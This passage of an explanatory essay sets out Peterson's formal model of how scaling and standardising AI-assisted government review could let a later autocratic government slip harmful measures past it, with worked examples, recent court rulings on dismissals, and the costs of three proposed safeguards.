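*p* = 1 − exp(−*μ*), where *μ* = *μ*₀ + *η* × *x* × *s*

- *p* is the chance that an autocratic government finds at least one harmful action that passes review and lasts long enough to matter.
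- *μ* (mu) is the number of such actions to expect, and exp is the exponential function.
- *μ*₀ is the part of *μ* that would exist without any standardised AI review.
- *x* is scale, the share of official decisions that go through the AI-assisted process.
- *s* is codification, from 0 to 1, which measures how standardised and repeatable the review is.
- *η* (eta) is the extra risk that scale and codification create together. Better safeguards lower both *η* and *μ*₀.

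If *L* is the highest value of *p* that a country will accept, the process becomes too easy to exploit when scale exceeds this threshold:

critical *x* = (−ln(1 − *L*) − *μ*₀) / (*η* × *s*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With *L* = 50% and invented values of 0.1 for *μ*₀ and 2 for *η*, the government crosses the threshold when 59% of its decisions go through the process if codification is 0.5, or 33% if codification is 0.9. A government that adds one AI process at a time could cross the threshold without any single step seeming important.

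### When better records raise the risk

A hostile government can also break the law openly. Peterson combines the two possibilities:

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀) × exp(−*μ*)

*F*₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, and *F* is the chance that open or quiet abuse succeeds. Abuse counts as successful if courts and other overseers can no longer reliably stop the government, even if elections continue.

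Codification lowers *F*₀, because clear rules and records make violations easier to spot. The early steps help most, by exposing the blatant violations, and later ones add less. Meanwhile, each step makes the line easier to learn. More codification therefore raises the total risk once

(1 − *F*₀) × *η* × *x* > −∂*F*₀/∂*s*

The right-hand side is how fast the risk of open abuse falls as codification increases. The left-hand side is how fast the quiet route adds to the total. The table uses the same invented values, with half of all decisions going through the process. The chance that open abuse succeeds starts at 60% and falls steeply at first, as 0.6 × exp(−3*s*).

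| Codification (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 33% | 49% |
| 1 | 3% | 67% | 68% |

These percentages apply only if the next government is autocratic. If the chance of that is one in ten, the last column becomes 6.4%, 4.9% and 6.8%.

Codification combines auditability and standardisation, which Peterson also examines separately. Auditability means records that let outside overseers trace a decision, and more of it always lowers the risk in his model. Standardisation means fixed criteria that work the same way every time, and more of it always raises the risk. Governments tend to get both because they buy logs, templates and fixed criteria as one package. Staff shortages also encourage standardisation. Reviewers who can study 500 doubtful cases a year can cover 5% of 10,000 cases but only 1% of 50,000,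 so the city has to settle more of the rest by fixed rules.

### Why later governments only partly undo it

In Peterson's model, the institutions that adopt AI act in good faith and know that an autocrat may follow. They choose scale and codification to make this quantity as large as possible:

*λ* × *G* − *C* − *δ* × *Ω* × *F*

*G* is the public benefit of the system, *λ* (lambda) is the pressure to modernise, *C* is the cost of building and running it, and *Ω* (omega) is the loss if democratic control fails. When a budget crisis raises *λ*, the best choice shifts towards more AI, which needs more codification. If the safeguards stay the same, the country can cross the threshold even though everyone has weighed the danger.

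When the crisis ends, a democratic government would want to keep the records and make the review less standardised. But each further change may cost more than the last, and large systems cost more to change than small ones. The government may therefore stop too early, once the next change costs more than it seems worth. In the table's example, cutting standardisation from 1 to 0.59 would bring the chance of quiet abuse down to 50%, while stopping at 0.8 would leave it at 59%.

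### The case for written checks

Peterson does not test this theory on any real government. Its central result follows from his assumption that standardisation makes the line easier to learn. He accepts that codification could also settle enough of the legal grey area to weaken or even reverse this effect. Nobody has measured *η* for any country, so a government cannot know whether it has passed the point where more codification does harm.

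Peterson predicts that, after a change of power, actions that pass review despite public controversy will be more common in agencies where AI handles more decisions under more stable criteria. Peterson also predicts that governments that expanded AI during a crisis will later reverse only part of the expansion. Researchers could check both predictions.

Under his own formula, written checks reduce risk when AI handles few decisions. If a tenth of decisions go through the process instead of half, full codification cuts the total risk in the example from 64% to 28%.

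Written rules also give courts something to enforce. Reyes could call the violation obvious because the law required 30 days' notice. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let officers appeal their dismissals over diversity and accessibility work, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. In October, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that dismissals based directly on the president's constitutional powers had violated civil service law, according to Wagner's *Judge* (2026). In December another judge allowed an immigration judge to challenge a dismissal of this kind, according to Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026). The legality of such dismissals is still unsettled. Two immigration judges who lost before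 the Merit Systems Protection Board have taken their case to a federal appeals court, and a law professor told CBS News that he expects it to reach the Supreme Court.

Peterson also treats the safeguards as fixed when the new government arrives. The January 2025 dismissals suggest that they can change quickly, since a new president removed 17 watchdogs within a week of taking office. Open attacks on overseers also make quiet abuse easier, because fewer auditors are left to notice, for example, that one neighbourhood has received nearly all of the city's wrongful flags. Peterson recognises that his model may understate the danger for this kind of reason and leaves the weakening of safeguards to later work.

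None of this justifies vague rules or fewer records. Vague rules would give a hostile government more freedom and judges less to enforce. The more useful lesson is that it matters who can test measures against the review and how quickly someone can reverse a harmful one.

### Three remedies and what they would cost

Peterson would limit who can submit measures for review and how many versions they can try. In the example with 50 decision points, allowing five versions instead of ten lowers the chance of success from 92% to 71%. The limit would slow down honest governments too. A ministry that needs six drafts to fix a confusing benefits letter would have to wait for permission to submit the sixth. In an emergency, such a delay could hurt the people the ministry wants to help.

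If an institution outside the minister's control reviewed measures and said only which ones it had flagged, the minister's staff would have less feedback for improving the next attempt. The government would need extra reviewers, though, and honest officials would take longer to correct mistakes. Withholding reasons would also be awkward in a system meant to make government explain itself. The reviewers could instead give their reasons but keep every rejected version for the auditor, who would have good reason to investigate if one measure had forty rejected drafts.

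A harmful measure has less time to do damage if courts and overseers can undo it within weeks, but this requires more judges, investigators and money. Faster remedies would also interrupt lawful policies, and an honest government's opponents could use them to block programmes they had failed to defeat in a vote. A short suspension that the council can lift by public vote, as in the rule proposed earlier for benefits models, would limit this disruption.

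Peterson accepts that these remedies can't remove the risk. A fair hearing takes time, nothing can entirely stop a government from trying, and the review must stay close enough to real enforcement to be useful. The safeguards also have to cover every decision point, because a hostile government needs to get only one harmful measure through.

The remedies also need to be in place before the government expands its use of AI. The savings from AI come quickly, but independent reviewers take time to set up because they need a law, a budget and trained staff. An honest government would have to put off some of the savings and pay for protection that may matter only after it has left office.
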